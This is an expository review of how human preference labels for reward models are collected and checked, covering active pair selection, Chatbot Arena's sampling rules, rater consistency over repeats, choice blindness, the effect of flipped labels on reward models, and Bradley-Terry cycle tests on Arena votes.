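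The information gain formula treats a question as easy if the score gap between the two answers is likely to be large, whichever reward function is correct. This can be a poor guide to how hard it is to compare texts, because the formula has no term for reading time or expertise. For example, two long answers about tax law may differ greatly in quality, yet a rater may need ten minutes to find the error in one of them.

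### Replayed crowd labels

Zhou and Bıyık compared active selection with random selection for five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Their twelve tasks involved simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and navigation through mazes. The main experiment started with eight labelled pairs, and simulated raters then answered 60 queries about short stretches of movement. About 5% to 15% of their answers were wrong. The algorithm chose queries from 150,000 pairs by expected information gain.

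The table gives the gain from active selection, averaged over the tasks and 12 runs. The measure is the normalised area under the learning curve, which shows how well the model predicts held-out answers.

| How the method estimates uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a normal curve around the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
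| Random sampling of last-layer weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF, the new method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods. PreferenceEKF, which updates a normal distribution over a few hundred combinations of the network's weights, gained little. But even with random queries, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble of five networks did with actively selected ones. On these tasks, a better model of uncertainty therefore raised scores more than better queries did for the older methods.

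The gains disappeared when Zhou and Bıyık replaced the simulated answers with crowd-sourced human ones. They repeated the comparison on all twelve tasks with five runs each, and none of the five methods did better with active than with random selection. All five also predicted the human answers poorly. Five runs might be too few to detect the smallest gains in the table, but the ensemble's gain with simulated answers was almost five times the standard deviation between runs, so an effect of that size should have been visible.

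Zhou and Bıyık suggest that the crowd workers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single person cannot represent. That would explain both the poor predictions and the lack of a gain, but they did not test it, for instance by training on one worker's answers at a time. Carelessness could have the same effect, as could a mismatch between what people notice in a clip and the measurements of position and speed that the reward model receives. The result suggests that findings from simulated answers may not hold for human ones, though the experiment used small networks and 60 queries, a very different setting from a large reward model trained on text.

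### How Chatbot Arena chose its pairs

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A user types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The platform can choose which two models answer, but it cannot choose the prompt.

The rule in the 2024 paper gave each pair of models a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval around its win rate:

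probability of choosing a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes a pair already has, and V is its estimated variance. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be chosen as one with 1,000. Pairs with more variable results are also chosen more often.

Chiang and colleagues estimated how many fewer votes the active rule needs by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and then drawing simulated votes from the fitted model. Estimating the win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 6,800 votes with random selection and 4,400 with the active rule, or 35% fewer. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 17,200 votes with random selection and 16,400 with the active rule, only 5% fewer.

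The second figure matters more for a leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores. The small saving fits the theory of fixed plans, in which random pairs already give good estimates of the scores because every vote also informs other pairs. When each pair's win rate is estimated separately, a vote informs only that pair, so directing votes to the pairs that need them helps more. Both figures assume that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the simulation generated them from that model.

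Uneven selection also affects the fit if real votes do not follow the model exactly, because the best-fitting scores then depend on how often each pair comes up. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing its pair. If one pair is four times as likely to come up as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. The weighted fit estimates the same scores as if all pairs were equally likely.

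By 2026 the platform had moved away from choosing pairs mainly by their confidence intervals. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated April 30, describes a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform". Arena adjusts this chance to protect the leaderboard and improve the user experience, such as by showing new or leading models more often. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models. A newer version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and the adjustments but no longer gives examples of the adjustments. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that since March 2026 the platform has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models.

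Showing new models more often has much the same effect as the old rule, because they have few votes and wide intervals. LMArena says it also shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this improves the user experience. It gave this explanation in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, after *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit covering 2 million battles, criticised the platform for giving a few companies disproportionate access to data and testing. The site depends on volunteers, and the most informative pair for the leaderboard may be two mediocre models that don't interest them.

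### When fewer labels cost more time

Most of these experiments count labels, but a developer who employs raters pays for their time. If an active method saves a share s of the labels and its pairs take r times as long to judge, the total rater time relative to random selection is

(1 − s) × r

Suppose random selection needs 10,000 labels at 30 seconds each, or about 83 hours. A method that saves 33% of the labels needs 6,700. If its pairs take 60 seconds each, the raters work for about 112 hours, 34% more than with random selection. The method saves time only if its pairs take less than about 45 seconds each.

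| Labels saved | Saving in rater time disappears if selected pairs take |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as long |
| 33% | 1.5 times as long |
| 50% | 2 times as long |
| 90% | 10 times as long |

The doubling is an assumption. Bıyık and colleagues measured difficulty with ratings instead of answer times, and answer times cannot be measured by replaying stored labels. Close pairs may well take longer, but a rule that avoids near-identical options could save time per label. Recording how long raters take under each rule would settle the question with little effort.

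Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per comparison but much less helpful per frame. Beyond a certain length, the time raters took to answer was roughly proportional to the length of the clip, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true. A developer who counted only comparisons would choose longer clips, even though the algorithm might learn less from each minute of the raters' time.

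The value of saving labels also depends on how long each judgement takes. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that further reductions in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check the facts in chatbot responses, each comparison took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, 5,000 comparisons would take 333 hours. Using a third fewer would save about 110 hours, provided that the selected pairs took no longer to judge.

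An acquisition function can take rating time into account. Bıyık and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stopping when every question's value is negative. Suppose one pair offers 0.5 bits and takes 60 seconds, while another offers 0.3 bits and takes 30. If the developer values a second of rater time at 0.008 bits, the first pair has a net value of 0.02 bits and the second 0.06, so the algorithm asks about the second. Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule only with simulated users, and their main test penalized questions that differ in several features at once. To penalize time instead, a developer would first have to predict how long a rater will need for each pair.

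## Repeat and swap studies: whether one rater's judgements are stable

The Bradley-Terry model allows a rater to choose differently when the same pair comes up again, as long as the latent utility behind the answers stays fixed. If the rater chooses the first response with probability p each time, independently, then

chance of the same choice twice = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a rater judges the same pair twice and the answers are independent, the chance that they match is 50%, 61%, 79% and 96% for score gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 4. The chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring the first output. Since p(1 − p) is also the Fisher information of an answer, the most informative pairs for estimating the size of a gap are those on which raters most often reverse themselves.

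More answers average out these reversals, but they don't correct a shift that pushes answers in one direction. Suppose response A is 0.5 log-odds points better than B, and being on the left adds 1 to a response's log-odds of being chosen. If A is always on the left, the estimated gap approaches 1.5, and more answers make that wrong estimate look more certain. Showing A on the left half the time brings the estimate to about 0.4. Developers can easily randomise positions, but a project normally gives all its raters the same instructions, so any effect of the wording stays in the data.

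### Preferences formed while answering

Long before reward models existed, psychologists doubted that people have fixed utilities. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and applies it to RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Such answers, from people who have no opinion but reply anyway, are now called non-attitudes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people often chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Slovic later argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while being questioned, from whatever considerations seem relevant then.

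People may also not know what influenced them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would score the rightmost pair about 1.4 higher than the leftmost, even though the two were identical.

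Non-attitudes are the milder problem for the model. If half of the raters answer at random and the others choose A over B with a true gap of 2, the pooled answers still rank A above B but shrink the gap to 0.8. Constructed preferences can be harmless too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can defensibly train on it. Constructed preferences become a problem when the contexts in the data all favour the same output.

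### The same comparison, asked twice

The most direct test of stability is to show a rater the same two responses again after a delay. Very few researchers have done this with AI outputs. In one small test, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one from a model with access to their stored memories and one from the same model without them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

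Participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had first called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals.

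A repeat rate of 68% is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts if raters choose the better response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.4. The result is therefore compatible with fixed utilities and a good deal of noise. Near-identical texts probably didn't cause that noise, because a language model had first picked the 15 pairs per person that differed most substantially. Because consistency was low, the researchers evaluated their reward model only on "much better" answers, which left 291 of 673 clear choices. Its 73% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict slight preferences.

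*Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) reports nearly a million pairwise results from researchers and paid workers, who ranked five translations at a time. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across ten translation directions, judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts at a kappa of 0.29 to 0.58 and with each other at 0.17 to 0.30. Self-agreement averaged about 0.49, which would mean giving the same verdict about 66% of the time if "better", "worse" and "tied" were equally common.

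In the most thorough repeat studies of pairwise choices, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled.

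On three pairs designed to be uncontroversial, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs they did so 86% to 88% of the time, which implies that two answers from the same person would match roughly 80% of the time. Misclicks explain little of this inconsistency, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

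On one of the controversial pairs, the group split 53% to 47%, but the average participant made the same choice 86% of the time. If everyone had drawn answers from one shared utility, individuals would have been nearly as divided as the group. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people, which researchers could not have learned from one vote per person.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on difficult pairs. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are not just random noise, but the formula at the start of this section predicts the same pattern from random draws alone, because difficult pairs have small gaps.

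Their evidence of drift over time is better. They fitted a separate choice model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Random error would not grow with the time between sessions. The correlation is weak (−0.12), so most of the instability probably has other causes. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, which could mean that they had made up their minds or were tired, but it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

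Unstable raters were also harder to predict. Bradley-Terry neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that active selection can amplify such problems.

Stability also depends on the question raters are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI responses were. When they saw a pair again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But similarity is a narrower question than which response is better, and a one-point move near the middle of a preference scale can change which response is preferred.

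A changed answer may also be the better one. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of AI-generated images again after six months. The rater had become more sensitive to errors, such as a cane used in the wrong way, and lowered several scores on closer inspection. The images whose scores changed were not especially ambiguous. Averaging the two rounds would give the earlier scores, made when the rater overlooked these errors, as much weight as the later ones.

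### Swapped choices

Wu tested whether people notice when someone replaces the response they chose. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw only the chosen response on a new page and had to justify choosing it. In four cases per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, with a heading identifying it as the participant's choice. Participants objected in 18 of these 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

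This effect is called choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped photographs of faces, and participants did not notice 87% of the swaps. Wu also had language models classify what participants wrote after each swap, and checked the classifications by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
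| Reasons that fit the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Praise too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

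The experiment shows that people remember poorly which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, and that many will defend the other one if told it was theirs. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, so the recorded label was still the participant's own, and no one was asked to compare the same pair again. A person can pick a response for a good reason and forget its wording a minute later. In a third of the trials, the reasons participants gave still fitted the original response, which would be surprising if they had chosen at random.

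Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards, and paid workers have little reason to dispute what a web page shows them. More worryingly, participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That suggests many choices were weak or careless, although differences in taste would also lower the agreement.

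Wu lists measuring test-retest stability as future work. Showing each pair again after an unnoticed swap would be a natural way to measure it. In earlier work with faces that Wu cites, false feedback about people's preferences affected their later choices, so telling raters what they prefer can change their preferences.

Simulated raters have a related weakness. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Acceptance by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 52% when the conversation contained only a bare label instead. When told directly that the other response was much better, the typical model agreed 91% of the time.

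### Ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, rather than AI outputs, from 0 to 100. The researchers used language-model embeddings to find similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

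By this measure, 36% of similar pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main figure is 20% of 683 pairs, but a robustness check with the same thresholds gives 55% of 43,933 pairs. Neither figure is a test-retest rate. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind PRISM's main figure had identical responses, so many of the differences may reflect better and worse answers to the same prompt.

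Only 44 cases matched in prompt, response and model. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, based mainly on whether a stable opinion about the content seemed plausible. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases cannot show how often exact repeats agree. The scores are also ratings, which shift with a rater's standards more than comparisons do.

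PluriHarms shows the difference between random and systematic variation more clearly. It contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
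| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

More than a fifth of raters changed their score drastically for the app, and about the same share did for the reactor. The app changes cancelled out and left the average almost the same, while the reactor average moved by 15 points. More raters would average out the noise in the app scores but wouldn't remove the shift in the reactor scores. That shift could be partly justified, because one wording mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, and only one researcher judged whether the two were equivalent.

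Removing inconsistent raters reportedly reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The filter compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. It did not use repeated or even similar prompts, so a rater who carefully separates mild from severe requests on one theme can look inconsistent.

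Ghafouri and colleagues ran a simulation with five raters per prompt. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The choice of raters therefore matters, but those in the less consistent half may have been more permissive rather than unstable.

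Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that labelling projects include real repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A measured consistency of 68% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with those 500 repeats, but about 20 points with the 20 repeats per rater that they consider enough to judge an individual.

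### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To see how much unstable labels matter, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 2B as reward models on about 161,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, with the winner and loser swapped in some of them. Wu measured the margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one in held-out comparisons. It halved when 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, changed much less. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

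The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the margin suffers first. Swapping a random share s of the labels changes a choice probability p to

p(1 − 2s) + s

Swapping labels pulls every probability towards 50%, but none crosses it until half the labels are swapped. The responses therefore stay in the same order while the gaps between them shrink. A gap of 1 halves when 23% of labels are swapped, and a gap of 4 halves at about 10%. No gap should need more than 25% to halve, so Gemma's higher figure probably also depends on how closely the network fitted its training data.

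RLHF uses the size of the gaps between reward scores as well as their order, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a harmful change. Wu also tested the corrupted DeBERTa and Gemma models by using their scores to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. With half the labels swapped, the labels contained no information, so the selected responses were no better than random ones. The reward model's top score still rose with the number of candidates, because the maximum of a larger sample tends to be higher.

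Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the closest pairs nearly eliminated the margin in both models, while swapping the clearest ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa's choices differed from those of its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs when the closest pairs were swapped, 23% when the clearest were, and 20% when a random 30% were. The larger effect of swapping close pairs is surprising, because the training loss gives a wrong label more weight on a clear pair than on a close one. Wu attributes it to the reward model learning disproportionately from close pairs, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

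The experiment also exaggerates the harm from ordinary indecision, because Wu reversed the judgement on every close pair, while a rater who guesses on those pairs gets only about half of them wrong. Reversing them all is closer to a consistent bias on close pairs, such as a habit of choosing the longer response.

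## Vote records: agreement between raters and fit to one scale

A rater whose answers never change can still disagree with everyone else. Vote records show how common this is when several people have judged the same pair. If the records cover many pairs, they also show whether one set of scores can describe the pooled votes.

### How often raters agree

Agreement depends heavily on the material. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two raters choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from coin flips. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of language model responses, even though raters could declare a tie. For the HH-RLHF dataset, Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and the paid annotators. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs from dementia-care dialogues and reached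 a kappa of 0.52.

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers compared graphic designs that four AI models had made from the same prompts.

| Split among five designers | Share of pairs | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 6% |
| 4 to 1 | 36% | 31% |
| 3 to 2 | 47% | 63% |

These splits imply that two designers agree on about 58% of pairs. On nearly half the pairs, a single designer's vote has only a 60% chance of matching the panel's majority.

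Some published figures are much higher because the researchers removed disagreement before measuring it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs, weighted to penalise large differences on their six-point scale more than small ones. They had collected three to five answers per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five raters could give only two answers, at least three would always match, so this filter would produce perfect agreement even if everyone guessed. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after a similar filter and extra manual checks. Filtering may well produce cleaner training labels, but the filtered labels are poor evidence of how often people disagree.

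### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual raters' answers in two datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and the unfiltered HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, or just over 30% of the two together. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

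They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table omits some smaller categories and one for safety concerns.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
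| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so raters might still disagree about which is better even if they were more careful.

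Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their evidence that preferences are the cause is weaker than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the texts. If one rater picks the long response and another the short one, length is a plausible reason, but each might have made the opposite choice a day later. Three of the researchers labelled the same 100 examples and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58 in the two datasets).

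*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, classifies disagreement by its source (the data, the task or the annotator) and separately by whether it is systematic or random. A model can learn only the systematic part. A rater's preference for short answers, for example, is systematic if it also appears on other prompts. *TASTE* reports some evidence of such consistency. In one group of designers, the pair who disagreed most included the same person on all five criteria, and in the other group it included the same person on three of four. This could reflect unusual taste or less careful work.

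### The cycle-sum test

Low agreement between raters is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the model represents this as a score gap of 0.41. But the gaps must add up across pairs, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

Bradley-Terry log-odds are score differences, so they sum to zero around any cycle of pairs. In the cycle from A to B, B to C and C back to A, for example, each score is added once and subtracted once. Xing (2026) also proves the converse in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*: if the compared pairs connect all the items and the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, a set of scores reproduces all the probabilities exactly.

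Suppose raters compare each pair of three responses equally often, with these results:

| Pair | Share of votes | Log-odds | Share predicted by the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.405 | 54% |
| B over C | 80% | 1.386 | 74% |
| A over C | 70% | 0.847 | 76% |

The majorities are transitive, with A first, B second and C third, but the cycle sum is 0.405 + 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.944. The sum would be zero only if A beat C at odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or in 86% of votes. No scores can produce all three results, so the best fit spreads the error over all three pairs.

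Xing measures such misfit as a cyclic share. The calculation uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds, then divides the sum of the squared remainders by the sum of the squared log-odds. If pairs have unequal numbers of votes, it weights each square by the pair's share of the votes. Here the remainder on each pair is a third of 0.944, or 0.315. The squared remainders add up to 0.30 and the squared log-odds to 2.80, so the cyclic share is 11%. In the Condorcet example, where each response beats the next by two votes to one, the cyclic share is 100%.

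The test of fit to one scale requires cycles in the comparison graph. The number of independent cycles in a connected graph is the number of compared pairs minus the number of items, plus one. A chain or a star has no cycles, so any votes collected on such a plan will fit the Bradley-Terry model, even if the raters' preferences don't follow one scale.

### Chatbot Arena under the test

Xing applied the test to a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the battles, then kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and then only the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, with 43 independent cycles.

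Any finite set of votes has some cyclic share by chance. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores, used them to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes with the same number per pair, and calculated the cyclic share of each. The average was 2.5%, compared with 4.2% in the real votes, a level that only 0.8% of the artificial sets would be expected to reach (p = 0.008). No single triangle of models stood out, so the small excess is spread over the whole graph.

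The result is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side. On the same 74 pairs the p-value rises to 0.06, and the result is no longer significant when pairs with fewer votes are also included. Xing attributes this to ties pulling all the log-odds towards zero and diluting the signal. That may be right, but the rejection of a single scale still depends partly on how the analyst treats ties, which make up almost a third of the data.

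The misfit is also small. Xing finds that the best scores predict votes slightly worse than each pair's own win rate does, with a loss of 0.0034 bits per comparison, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. Part of this loss is sampling noise, and a rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits, about the loss from predicting 50% for a pair whose true win rate is 52%. An error of two points is too small to detect in any one pair, since each has about 200 votes and a standard error of 3.5 points, but the test can detect it by combining the evidence from all 74 pairs.

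### Where the misfit is, and why the ranking survives it

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for a pattern in the misfit using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They suspected that people compare closely related models on the few details in which they differ, which would make the votes more one-sided than the models' scores imply. To test this, they multiplied the score gap by a factor k that depends on how two models are related:

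log-odds of A over B = k · (sA − sB)

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, the estimate of k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Counting ties as half wins lowers the three estimates to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, in line with Xing's weaker result. Xing attributes the misfit to raters' limited attention, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention would make votes between hard-to-distinguish models less one-sided, and they found that these votes were more one-sided.

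A factor of this kind changes the size of a model's lead but not which model leads, so it can make the cycle sums nonzero without creating any majority cycles. Bakshi and colleagues found that more flexible statistical models, which can represent real cycles, predicted held-out votes almost no better than simpler ones.

Correcting for related models hardly changes the leaderboard. The largest score change was 8 points on the platform's Elo scale, or about one percentage point in the chance of winning an even match, and no model moved more than three places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and these votes mostly determine the scores. The ranking also depends only on the order of the scores, which small errors in the gaps between them seldom change.

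The error matters more to a company checking whether its new model beats the old one. Plain scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate such a win rate to within 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many there were, because more data do not remove a bias in the model.

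It is unclear whether reward models have the same problem. Two responses sampled from one language model are also closely related. Bakshi and colleagues estimated k at 1.17 for such pairs in a dataset of human preferences between summaries, but they did not find the effect in the training portion alone.

### Cycles within one person

Pooled votes can fail the test even when every rater is consistent, so evidence about individuals has to come from elsewhere. The best-known source is the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Eight participants chose between five gambles offered in pairs, seeing each of the ten pairs 20 times with other questions in between. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a participant chose it more than half the time, and reported that some participants' preferences formed cycles.

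Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute this on two grounds. First, a 1985 reanalysis with the correct test found that only one of the violations was significant, although a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis supported Tversky. Second, a person can have a consistent ranking at every moment and still produce a cycle over time. In their example, a professor always meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes, and over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Her three days play the same role as the three voters in the Condorcet cycle.

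Changing preferences can explain only so much. Any ranking of three items agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However someone mixes rankings over time, therefore,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The professor example is exactly at the limit. The worked triangle above totals 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.7, which is below the limit, so raters who each have a consistent ranking could have produced it even though it fails the Bradley-Terry test. Regenwetter and colleagues checked limits of this kind in 107 sets of choices pooled across people. Twelve sets exceeded them. Four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

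None of these experiments used AI outputs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which proposes a reward model that can represent cycles, describes cyclic patterns as often present in human feedback and cites Tversky in support. Tversky's experiment is weak evidence for that, because it is disputed and involved eight people choosing between gambles.

### Cycles among responses to one prompt

*TASTE* comes closer, because each designer compared all six pairs of the four images made from one prompt. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles within any designer's answers across 3,600 sets of six comparisons. This is surprisingly consistent, since people in the repeat studies in the previous section often reversed themselves on close pairs, which should occasionally produce a cycle by accident. The procedure may have helped prevent cycles, because designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled.

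Depending on the criterion, the majority votes of the five designers formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, compared with 21% for raters who rank at random. No individual's answers contained a cycle, so all of these cycles came from pooling the votes. With panels of only five, many of them could be due to chance in who was on the panel, and a larger group might have a clear order.

The low rates of cycles count against only some kinds of faction, though Zhu and colleagues argue that they rule out factions with opposing tastes. If three designers share one ranking and the other two hold its exact reverse, the majority always follows the three and never cycles. On five of the nine criteria, the rates were also not significantly below the random rate.

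Cycles may also be a sign that responses are hard to tell apart. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discarded comparisons on which language-model judges had been intransitive. Human agreement was 34% on the discarded data and 53% on the rest, as one would expect if the judges were intransitive mostly where the responses were close.

### What vote records cannot settle

In Chatbot Arena, users bring their own prompts, so a model's win rate is an average over different questions as well as different people. This averaging alone can make the votes fail a test of fit to one scale. Suppose that on coding prompts model A has a score of 2 and models B and C have 0, while on writing prompts A and B have 2 and C has 0. Bradley-Terry holds exactly for each kind of prompt. If half the votes come from each, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69%, and A beats C 88%. The log-odds are 0.80, 0.80 and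 2.00, so the cycle sum is −0.40 instead of 0.

Bakshi and colleagues tried to remove this effect by scoring each model separately on each of 20 topics, and their factors stayed above 1. But 20 topics is a coarse division, and differences between voters remain. Xing also accepts that pooling over prompts and raters could explain the excess cyclic share.

The records also cover only the pairs that the platform chose to show. Xing's 74 pairs are 15% of the 496 possible pairs of 32 models. The other 422 had fewer than 100 decisive votes each, so the main result does not cover them.

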